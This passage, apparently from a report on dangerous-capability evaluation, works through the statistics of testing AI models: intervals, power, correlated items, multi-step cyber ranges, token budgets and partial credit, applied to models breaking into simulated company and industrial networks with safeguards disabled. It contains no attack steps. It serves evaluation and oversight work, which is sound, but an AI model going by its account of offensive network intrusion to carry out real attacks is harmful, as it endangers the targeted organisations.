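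Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, may not remove this variation. In the software tasks, it persisted even at temperature zero. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature because this changes the behaviour under test and may turn variation between runs into variation between items. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, it gets every question above 50% right and every question below 50% wrong. The variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs will not reduce it.

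On questions with one-word answers, testers can instead use the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which removes the variation between runs. This is a second advantage of a continuous metric, besides its effect on apparent jumps. Testers can't use this method for tasks in which the model has to take many actions.

### Related items

These formulas assume independent items. Several hacking tasks built around the same kind of software flaw are not independent, since a model that can exploit the flaw will tend to pass them all. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group:

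design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With 100 items in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test is as informative as about 53 independent items. With a correlation of 0.74, it is as informative as about 13.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the higher correlation on a set of school mathematics problems in which many items are variants of one template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. The usual 95% interval did not widen to reflect this, and it contained the true score only about half the time. Increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten lowers the standard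 deviation by only about 2%.

Not all groups matter this much. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random from all 500 raised the standard deviation by about a quarter. Testers have to measure the correlation in a cyber or biology suite, but they may already have the data, because they can estimate it from earlier models' results on the same tasks. On the software tasks, results from three earlier systems were nearly enough to plan the test of a new one.

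Repeated answers to one prompt are also related items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. This implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to users.

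### When a test is too small for the usual interval

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the rule is unreliable on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest when a model passes every item or none. A score of 10 out of 10 gives an estimated standard error of zero, even though ten successful runs don't prove that the model never fails.

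Intervals can also be unreliable when scores are less extreme. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests with known true success rates. On tests with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which testers calculate by repeatedly resampling their results, were also too narrow.

Two alternatives worked well on tests of every size. One is the Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which success rates are plausible and updates it with the results. The other is the Wilson interval, published in 1927. For each possible true rate, it asks what the standard error would be if that rate were correct, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For k successes in n runs, the limits are:

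(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

For 10 successes in 10 runs, this gives a range from 72% to 100%.

### Three successes in ten against six in ten

Claude Mythos Preview's observed success rate on The Last Ones rose from 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 to 6 of 10 in May. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the second result came from a newer version of the model.

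The Wilson interval for the first result runs from 11% to 60%, and for the second from 31% to 83%. The overlap is a reason for caution but isn't conclusive, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test compares the results directly. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two versions were equally capable, any nine runs would be as likely as any other nine to be the successful ones, and a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want p to be below 0.05 before they call a difference significant, so the doubled success rate is compatible with no change in capability.

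The true success rate may still have changed. Even if it had doubled, from 30% to 60%, ten runs of each version would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 40 runs of each. Bowyer and colleagues also note that Fisher's test is overly cautious on small samples. A Bayesian calculation that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand gives a 90% probability that the newer version is better, which is a good reason to suspect an improvement.

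The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs. If the earlier version also had ten runs on Cooling Tower, Fisher's test for that range alone gives a p-value of 0.21. Combining the two ranges gives about 0.07, which is much stronger evidence than either result alone but still misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

The same post reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The comparison with the newer Mythos Preview is again 3 against 6, so the range cannot show which model is the better attacker.

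### Comparing models item by item

Testers can learn more from a suite by comparing two models item by item. Suppose an older model solves 20 of 40 tasks and a newer one solves 28. A test that treats these results as unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.11. But if the newer model solved the same 20 tasks plus eight more, the models differ on only those eight. If each of the eight were equally likely to favour either model, all of them would favour the same model less than 1% of the time. If the newer model had instead gained 14 tasks and lost six, the totals would be the same, but the item-by-item comparison would give a p-value of about 0.12.

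Miller expresses this through the variance of the difference between two scores:

variance of difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The same items tend to be hard for different models, so the covariance is usually positive, which makes the paired comparison more precise. It needs no extra runs, but it requires each model's result on every item, which published totals don't provide. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of its FrontierCyber suite, so its testers could make this comparison. Runs on a single cyber range can't be paired, because one model's first run doesn't correspond to the other model's first run.

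### What current suites can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a test will show a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller rearranges the calculation to find the smallest difference that a suite can detect with that power, using a two-sided 5% standard of significance:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √((D + 2R/K) ÷ n)

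Here R is the average variance between runs of one item. D measures how much the gap between the two models' true success rates varies from item to item. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, then R is 1/6 and D is 1/12. (Miller's worked example gives D as 1/9, apparently by a slip. He calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference when run variation is absent, while the stated assumptions give 727.)

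The last column below uses this formula for tests with more than one item, assuming one run per item if the test consists of written questions or if an item counts as solved when any run succeeds. For the single cyber range, the column shows the exact result from Fisher's test. The tests cover hacking, biology and chemistry knowledge, and autonomous software work.

| Test | Items | Runs per item | Reported result and error | Smallest detectable change |
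|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | 1 | 10 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10; chart shows lowest and highest run | 65 points, from 30% to 95% |
| Cybench, Anthropic's selection | 35 | 10 | 100% | 16 points |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 197 | success in any run counts | 19 solved | 13 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 1 | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 9 points |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1 | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 5 points |
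| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10 | 63.5%; standard deviation between runs 1.1 points | 4 points |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a perfect score on Cybench. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, so there is a ceiling effect and the suite could not have detected any improvement.

These estimates are rough. If items are related, the smallest detectable changes are larger. Pass rates near 0% or 100% vary less than the formula assumes, so for FrontierCyber, where Sol solved about a tenth of the challenges, the smallest detectable change is probably nearer 10 points than 13. Even so, the question sets can detect modest changes in what a model knows, while the test closest to a real attack can detect only a change from occasional to almost certain success.

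Published error bars often describe different things. On AISI's chart of steps completed in The Last Ones, the shading extends from the lowest run to the highest. This range tends to widen as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows. For its estimates of how long a task models can complete, AISI resamples both tasks and runs, which captures both sources of error. However, the estimates for the longest tasks rest on only six items. For its expert-level hacking challenges, AISI reports five runs per model but doesn't give the number of challenges, which affects the error more than the number of runs does.

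### Detecting a change and bounding a rate

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, includes a power analysis of eight safety suites. It estimates how often each suite would show a statistically significant improvement if one model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts and its successor to 0.5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
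| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

XSTest had the lowest power of the eight and SafetyBench the highest. With AdvBench, testers could expect about five harmful answers from the first model and two or three from the second, a difference that chance produces easily. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model if testers look only for an improvement, and 4,670 if they look for a change in either direction. The first figure comes from:

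n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005²

The 1% rate is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough statistical power to detect a halving of that rate. The two ends of the range also come from suites that weren't designed to provoke harmful answers. XSTest uses safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. All eight suites concern safety rather than dangerous ability, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare success.

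A suite that is too small to detect a change in a rate may still be large enough to set an upper limit on it. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, it would answer all 520 AdvBench prompts harmlessly only 0.5% of the time. Finding no harmful answers on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1%, even though the suite would usually miss a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Ruling out 1% at the usual 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. Detecting a change is harder because it means comparing two uncertain scores instead of comparing one with a fixed number.

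Both tasks quickly become infeasible as events get rarer. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a run of AdvBench would produce no harmful responses 59% of the time, so seeing none is only weak evidence that the rate is lower.

The upper bound on a model's success rate is often what matters for a capability threshold. Gekker and colleagues describe a hypothetical threshold at which a model's attack code works 10% of the time. To show that a model falls below it, a developer needs 29 failures in a row, assuming the runs are independent.

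### Do hazardous tests need to be large?

Testers have good reasons for using few items. Bowyer and colleagues cite two examples of expert material: a collection of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a set of about 300 difficult problems to which more than 60 mathematicians contributed. A cyber range requires a working network. Hazardous items also have to stay secret, partly because a model may have memorised the answers to public ones, so developers cannot simply share one large collection. Gekker and colleagues recommend balancing quality and quantity when the budget is limited. They think a single excellent test rarely supports a meaningful conclusion, and that a large number of poor ones is usually no better.

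Large gains also need few runs to detect. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 90%, seven runs before and seven after are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one model fails all ten runs and its successor succeeds in five of ten, the difference is statistically significant. In the Firefox tests described earlier, successes rose from two in several hundred attempts to 181 with the next model, a difference that is clear without a statistical test.

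A well-designed test can also provide a lot of evidence from one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* illustrates this with invented rates. If an expert would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence if unsafe models produced harm 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones half as often. The expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on what happened before.

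This defence works for large changes on the tested items. It doesn't help with generalising beyond them, since a thousand runs on one network reveal little about how the model would do on another. Gekker and colleagues therefore want suites to include enough similar tasks to show whether a model was merely lucky or unlucky, as well as tasks that cover different kinds of weakness.

The defence also fails for moderate changes. Detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 40% on a single task takes about 360 runs of each model, but on most ranges each model is run only ten times. If the success rate rises by ten points with each of several releases, ten-run comparisons of successive models will probably show no significant change at any step, even as the models go from failing most of their attacks to completing most of them.

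## Why do multi-step attack tests turn quickly from failure to success?

An attack on a company network takes many steps, and getting stuck on any one of them can end it. If testers count only finished attacks, a model scores zero until it completes every step in one run. Small gains in the success rate at each step multiply, as gains on single tokens do under exact-match scoring.

### The arithmetic of a chain

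Suppose that an attack has n steps, that a model gets past each one with the same probability q whatever happened before, and that the run ends at the first step it cannot pass. Then:

chance of finishing = q^n

average number of steps completed = q + q² + … + q^n

For an attack of 32 steps, this gives:

| Reliability per step (q) | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
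| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

If an attack has 32 steps and a model must succeed at each one independently, raising its reliability per step from 90% to 98% raises its chance of finishing from 3% to 52%. A tester who ran the 90% model ten times would have a 71% chance of seeing no finished attack, even though that model completes about nine steps per run on average.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest chain that a model can finish at a chosen success rate s:

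length = ln(s) / ln(q)

A model that completes each step 98% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing an attack of about 34 steps. If it completes each step 99% of the time, it has the same chance of finishing about 69 steps. Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of the attack the model can finish at a given success rate.

How sudden the change is depends on how you measure improvement. To go from finishing 10% of 32-step attacks to finishing 90%, a model has to raise its reliability per step from 93.1% to 99.7%. That is a small rise in reliability, but it means cutting the failure rate about 21-fold, from 6.9% to 0.33%. If each release halved the failure rate, this would take four or five releases. On a single-step test, going from 10% to 90% takes only a ninefold cut. So the main effect of requiring many steps is to keep the score near zero for a long time while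 the model improves. The score shoots up between one release and the next only if the model itself also improves quickly.

### The simple model against "The Last Ones"

AISI's 32-step range allows a test of this arithmetic. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model finished, so pass/fail scoring would have shown no progress over the eighteen months. In the simple model, those averages imply that reliability per step rose from 63% to 91% and the chance of finishing rose from less than one in a million to about 5%.

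In later tests, which allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, models finished some attacks. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table compares the observed number of finished runs with two predictions calculated from the average number of steps.

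| Model | Average steps | Predicted finishes, equal steps | Predicted finishes, longer late steps | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 11% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 14% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 34% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 80% | 73% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The equal-steps model gets the general pattern right. The implied failure rate per step halved from 4.7% for Opus 4.6 to 2.4% for Mythos Preview, which was enough to go from never finishing to sometimes finishing. But the equal-steps model predicts too many finishes in every row. If it were correct, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview together would finish three or fewer of their 20 runs only about 5% of the time.

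The most likely reason is that the steps differ in difficulty. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints and says later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those 22 would take an expert about 6 hours, out of the 14 it then estimated for the whole range. If those were the first 22 steps, an expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each of them and 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

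The fourth column allows for this by using a suggestion from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. Ord reasons that a longer task contains more subtasks, and failing any of them can end the attempt. Steps that take three times as long then carry about three times the risk of failure. With this change, the predictions come much closer to the observed results. The fit is encouraging but rough. Each result comes from ten runs, AISI has since raised its estimate for the range to 20 hours, and the average of 28.5 steps may cover more models than the two with the best finishing rates.

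Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant within a task. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. On software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, success fell more slowly with task length than a constant rate implies. Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. But tasks also differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same curve even if the risk is constant within each one.

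In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that these curves cannot rule out a rising risk, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as a single run of a two-hour task. In an older release of METR's data, pairs of runs by five leading models succeeded together more often than a constant risk would imply. This suggests either that the risk rises or that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The shortage of finished runs on The Last Ones fits a rising risk, but the designers may simply have put the hard steps last.

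The simple model also assumes that earlier mistakes have no effect on later steps. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best in that experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. Earlier mistakes affected larger models just as much, but did not affect models that reason at length before answering. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. A single change in method can therefore raise a model's reliability across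 most of the range in the table.

Even an unchanged model will produce very different results from run to run. At 95% reliability per step, 23% of runs would fail within the first five steps and 19% would finish all 32 steps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested leading systems on another set of simulated networks, also reports large differences between runs, and says the systems had particular trouble with the long chains of actions that follow a break-in.

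### One hard step

A bottleneck would affect the results more than gradually lengthening steps do. Suppose a model mostly lacks the skill needed for step 12 of 32, but passes each of the other 31 steps 99.5% of the time.

| Chance of passing step 12 | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 12 |
| 50% | 43% | 20 |
| 90% | 77% | 28 |

Here the chance of finishing rises in direct proportion to a single skill, so small gains don't multiply. The average number of steps completed also jumps. It stays near 11 until the model learns to pass step 12, so partial credit gives no early warning.

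Something like this may have happened to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a record cannot show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long operation. If it lacked one skill, the next version could go much further once it has that skill, whereas a general weakness on long tasks would more likely fade gradually.

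Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has only seven steps, but they are hard. The best models of early 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third. If the steps were equally hard, that would correspond to about 57% reliability per step and a 2% chance of finishing. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish, but AISI reported that it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the result was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, a newer version finished 3 of 10 runs, the first completions by any model. With equally hard steps, that success rate would require about 84% reliability per step, but the newer version may instead have learned to get past one IT section.

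The same version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10. In a chain of 32 equal steps, the reliability of each step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to produce that doubling. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can bring a notable jump without a new release. A sharper change followed on a harder range, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

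### What the token budget does to the score

A model on a range can usually retry a step, so it fails the step only if it runs out of tokens before getting past it. A tester can therefore turn failure into success by raising the token limit. Suppose each try has an independent 50% chance of success. A model would then finish a 32-step attack about 1% of the time with three tries per step, 36% with five, and 97% with ten.

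Real models gain much less from extra tokens. On AISI's ranges, progress grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16, or just under two steps per doubling. In the equal-steps model, its failure rate per step fell from about 9% to 5%, whereas ten times as many independent tries would have cut it to almost zero. Most stalled runs were therefore probably stuck on something another try would not fix, such as a missing skill or an early misunderstanding.

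A modest gain in steps can still greatly raise the chance of finishing. By the same equal-steps calculation, Opus 4.6's chance of completing the range is about 5% with the smaller budget and 22% with the larger one. AISI notes that an attacker needs no particular technical sophistication to use a larger budget.

A token limit can also produce a score of zero, however many times the test is run. If a model needs at least 30 million tokens to finish an attack, every run limited to 10 million will fail. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a larger budget could put a model over a capability threshold, giving the hypothetical example of a success rate that rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. It adds that METR's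 results suggest some software tasks may not benefit in the same way.

The measured gap between two models also depends on the token limit, because newer models make better use of long runs. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart for The Last Ones, on which GPT-4o's curve flattens early while the newest models' curves climb steeply past 1 million tokens. A tight limit would make the generations look similar, and a later switch to a generous one would make the newest model seem to leap ahead. At very small budgets, even the models' ranking can change. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, including some that later got much further.

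AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks. The limit makes results comparable over the years, and without it the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate their time horizons (the length of task they complete at a given success rate). But results under the limit understate what those models can do. A fixed limit is reasonable for following a trend, but someone judging whether a model is dangerous needs results from budgets that an attacker could afford.

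Those budgets are not large. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds in one run in ten costs $850 per success. As testers raise the token cap, the cost per success usually falls at first because more runs succeed. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

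### Credit for part of an attack

Counting completed steps showed progress on The Last Ones long before any model finished it, but the resulting percentage is hard to interpret. The best run before Mythos Preview scored 69% if every step counts equally, 43% if steps are weighted by how long they take an expert, and 0% under pass/fail scoring; no calculation can settle which is right. If the designers had split the early reconnaissance into ten more steps, every model's average would have gone up without any change in ability.

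Harm also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps completed. In The Last Ones, the data leave the network only at the end, so a run that stalls at step 20 may have done little damage, unless a skilled attacker takes over.

A model can earn substantial partial credit on an attack test without completing a single attack. ExploitBench has 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and it gives credit for progress from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so partial credit distinguishes them. But Kimi K3 achieved full control on none of the tasks, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. If we treat the tasks as independent, 41 failures rule out a success rate above about 7%. A reader who saw only the 32% score might wrongly conclude that Kimi K3 could complete a third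 of such attacks.

The joint assessment avoids this misunderstanding by also listing the number of tasks on which each model reached each milestone, which doesn't require choosing weights. Readers can check the last milestone for complete attacks and the earlier ones for early warning. AISI's named milestones on The Last Ones could serve the same purpose if AISI reported the share of runs that reached each one. An average of 16 steps could mean that every run stops at step 16, or that half the runs stop immediately and half finish, and these cases call for very different responses.

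Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks, gives partial credit in another way, by splitting each task into a series of questions that ends with the request for the flag. It reports three scores, one for solving the task without the earlier questions, one for finding the flag after working through them, and one for the average share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Solved alone | Found the flag with guidance | Questions answered |
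|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

These 2024 results show that pass/fail scoring can miss large differences between models. Working alone, o1-preview solved only one more task than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it answered four times the share of the questions. A different model comes first in each column, but the differences in the first two columns amount to a few tasks and could easily be due to chance.

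The questions give hints. A model asked which file contains a flaw learns that one of the files does, so the last column overstates how far a model would get by itself. A model can also succeed without getting every step right. In an example from *Cybench*, GPT-4o got one of five questions wrong but still found the flag, so it scored 80% on a successful attack.

Unlike ordinary runs on a range, guided questions can test the end of an attack before any model gets there unaided. If a model always stops at step 11 on a range, testers learn nothing about its ability on steps 13 to 32. They could start some runs from a later checkpoint, much as the older test that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed measured each milestone separately. A model that can already do the last 20 steps needs only one more skill to finish the attack, but it may average the same on ordinary runs as a model that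 can do none of them.

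## Was the jump in cyber ability in 2026 real?

The gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, depends on the test. Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built, while Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed. On that evidence alone, the ability to break into a well-protected company network went from absent to dependable in one step. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew a similar conclusion in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). On other tests the gap is smaller: 23 percentage points on one suite of hacking challenges and one point on another group of tasks.

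### Eleven successes on one network

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers planted no weak route for models to find, so a model has to discover its own way through.

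Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Sol and Astra on this network. If the two models were equally capable and Sol had 12 runs, the probability of all 11 successes being Astra's would be less than one in a million. Even if Sol had only three runs, the probability would be about one in 360. The true success rates are less certain, and Astra may sometimes fail or Sol sometimes succeed. Eleven successes in a row are compatible with any true rate above about 76%, and 12 failures in a row with any rate below about 22%.

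All of these runs took place on one network, however, so Zero Energy counts as a single item, however many runs AISI adds.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out several caveats that AISI attached to the result. One is that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. If Sol had the same head start, the mistake cannot explain why it failed where Astra succeeded, but it could have affected the size of the gap. For example, if neither model could have broken in from outside, both would have scored zero in the intended set-up. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

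AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what members of the public could do with them. Disabling the safeguards helps when comparing ability, because a model that refuses to attack would otherwise look like a model that can't. The network had automated security controls but no team of defenders watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether either model could stay hidden from such a team.

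Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, which is the most important caveat in judging whether there was a jump. Solving times suggest how much extra time could matter. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, the model would have solved the range in at most five of its 11 runs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Both models score 100% on a pass/fail basis, so the improvement shows only in time and cost.

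If Sol is slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor that separates the two Astra models, it would typically need about 118 hours, and a tester who stopped much earlier would usually record a failure. This is only an illustration, since Sol may never have succeeded, however long it ran.

AISI was also struck that the Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. That could be a new ability, but models had less need for original research in the earlier ranges, where they could succeed by finding the planted route.

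### The same two models on other tests

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra and compared it with Sol on three suites. FrontierCyber's tasks use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios. The Atomic suite has shorter tasks in three areas. The table shows the scores that Irregular reports, plus the Zero Energy result.

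| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% | 100 | no finite value |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) | 23 | 3.5 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | no finite value |
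| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 3.9 |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% | 6 | no finite value |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 15 | no finite value |
| Atomic, Evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 | 1.0 |

The last column uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because gains in percentage points depend heavily on the starting score. The same fourfold increase in odds takes a model from 1% to 4%, from 27% to 60%, or from 90% to 97%. A small gain near 0% or 100% can therefore represent as much improvement as a large gain in the middle. When a score is exactly 0% or 100%, the observed odds are zero or infinite, and nobody can tell how much the model has improved.

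Even on this fairer scale, the improvement ranges from none to tenfold, so no single number describes how much better Astra is at hacking. FrontierCyber gives the best overall estimate because it has the most items. If the challenges are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gain runs from about 15 to 31 points. The improvement is real, but Astra still failed 140 of the 226 challenges. Irregular found that Sol had already discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

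The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Predicted difficulty evidently doesn't determine which challenges these models can solve, so the very large gain on Easy challenges doesn't mean that Astra improved mainly at simple work.

The apparent size of the jump also depends on the baseline. In Irregular's earlier assessment, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. On the version used for the comparison with Astra, it solved 15%. Astra's success rate on those same challenges was about two and a half times Sol's. Comparing Astra's new score with Sol's old one would make it look almost four times as high.

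On CyScenarioBench, much of the gain seems to be in reliability. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but earlier OpenAI models had already solved eight of those nine at some point. A model that succeeds often is much more dangerous than one that succeeds occasionally on the same scenarios, but a tester with enough runs could have seen the ability before it became reliable.

Sol was not the best earlier model on this benchmark either. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists scores of 29.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Astra leads Mythos 5 by about 22 points and Sol by about 32, so comparing two models from one company can make frontier progress look more abrupt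 than it was.

If both tests are long chains of equally hard steps, an improvement the size of the one on CyScenarioBench is unlikely to have produced the Zero Energy result. The rise from 27% to 59% would then mean that the failure rate per step fell by a factor of about 2.5. If the same factor separated the models on Zero Energy, and Astra's true success rate there were only 76%, Sol would have succeeded about half the time. The chance of it failing 12 runs in a row would be about 1 in 5,000.

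Zero Energy must therefore have depended on skills in which Astra had improved more than that, or contained a step that Sol couldn't pass within its budget. The calculation is slightly biased towards this conclusion, because averaging over ten scenarios of different difficulty tends to understate the improvement on each one. It also assumes that the ten scenarios are typical. By the formula used earlier for the smallest detectable change, ten scenarios are too few to reliably detect a difference much below 26 points, even with unlimited runs.

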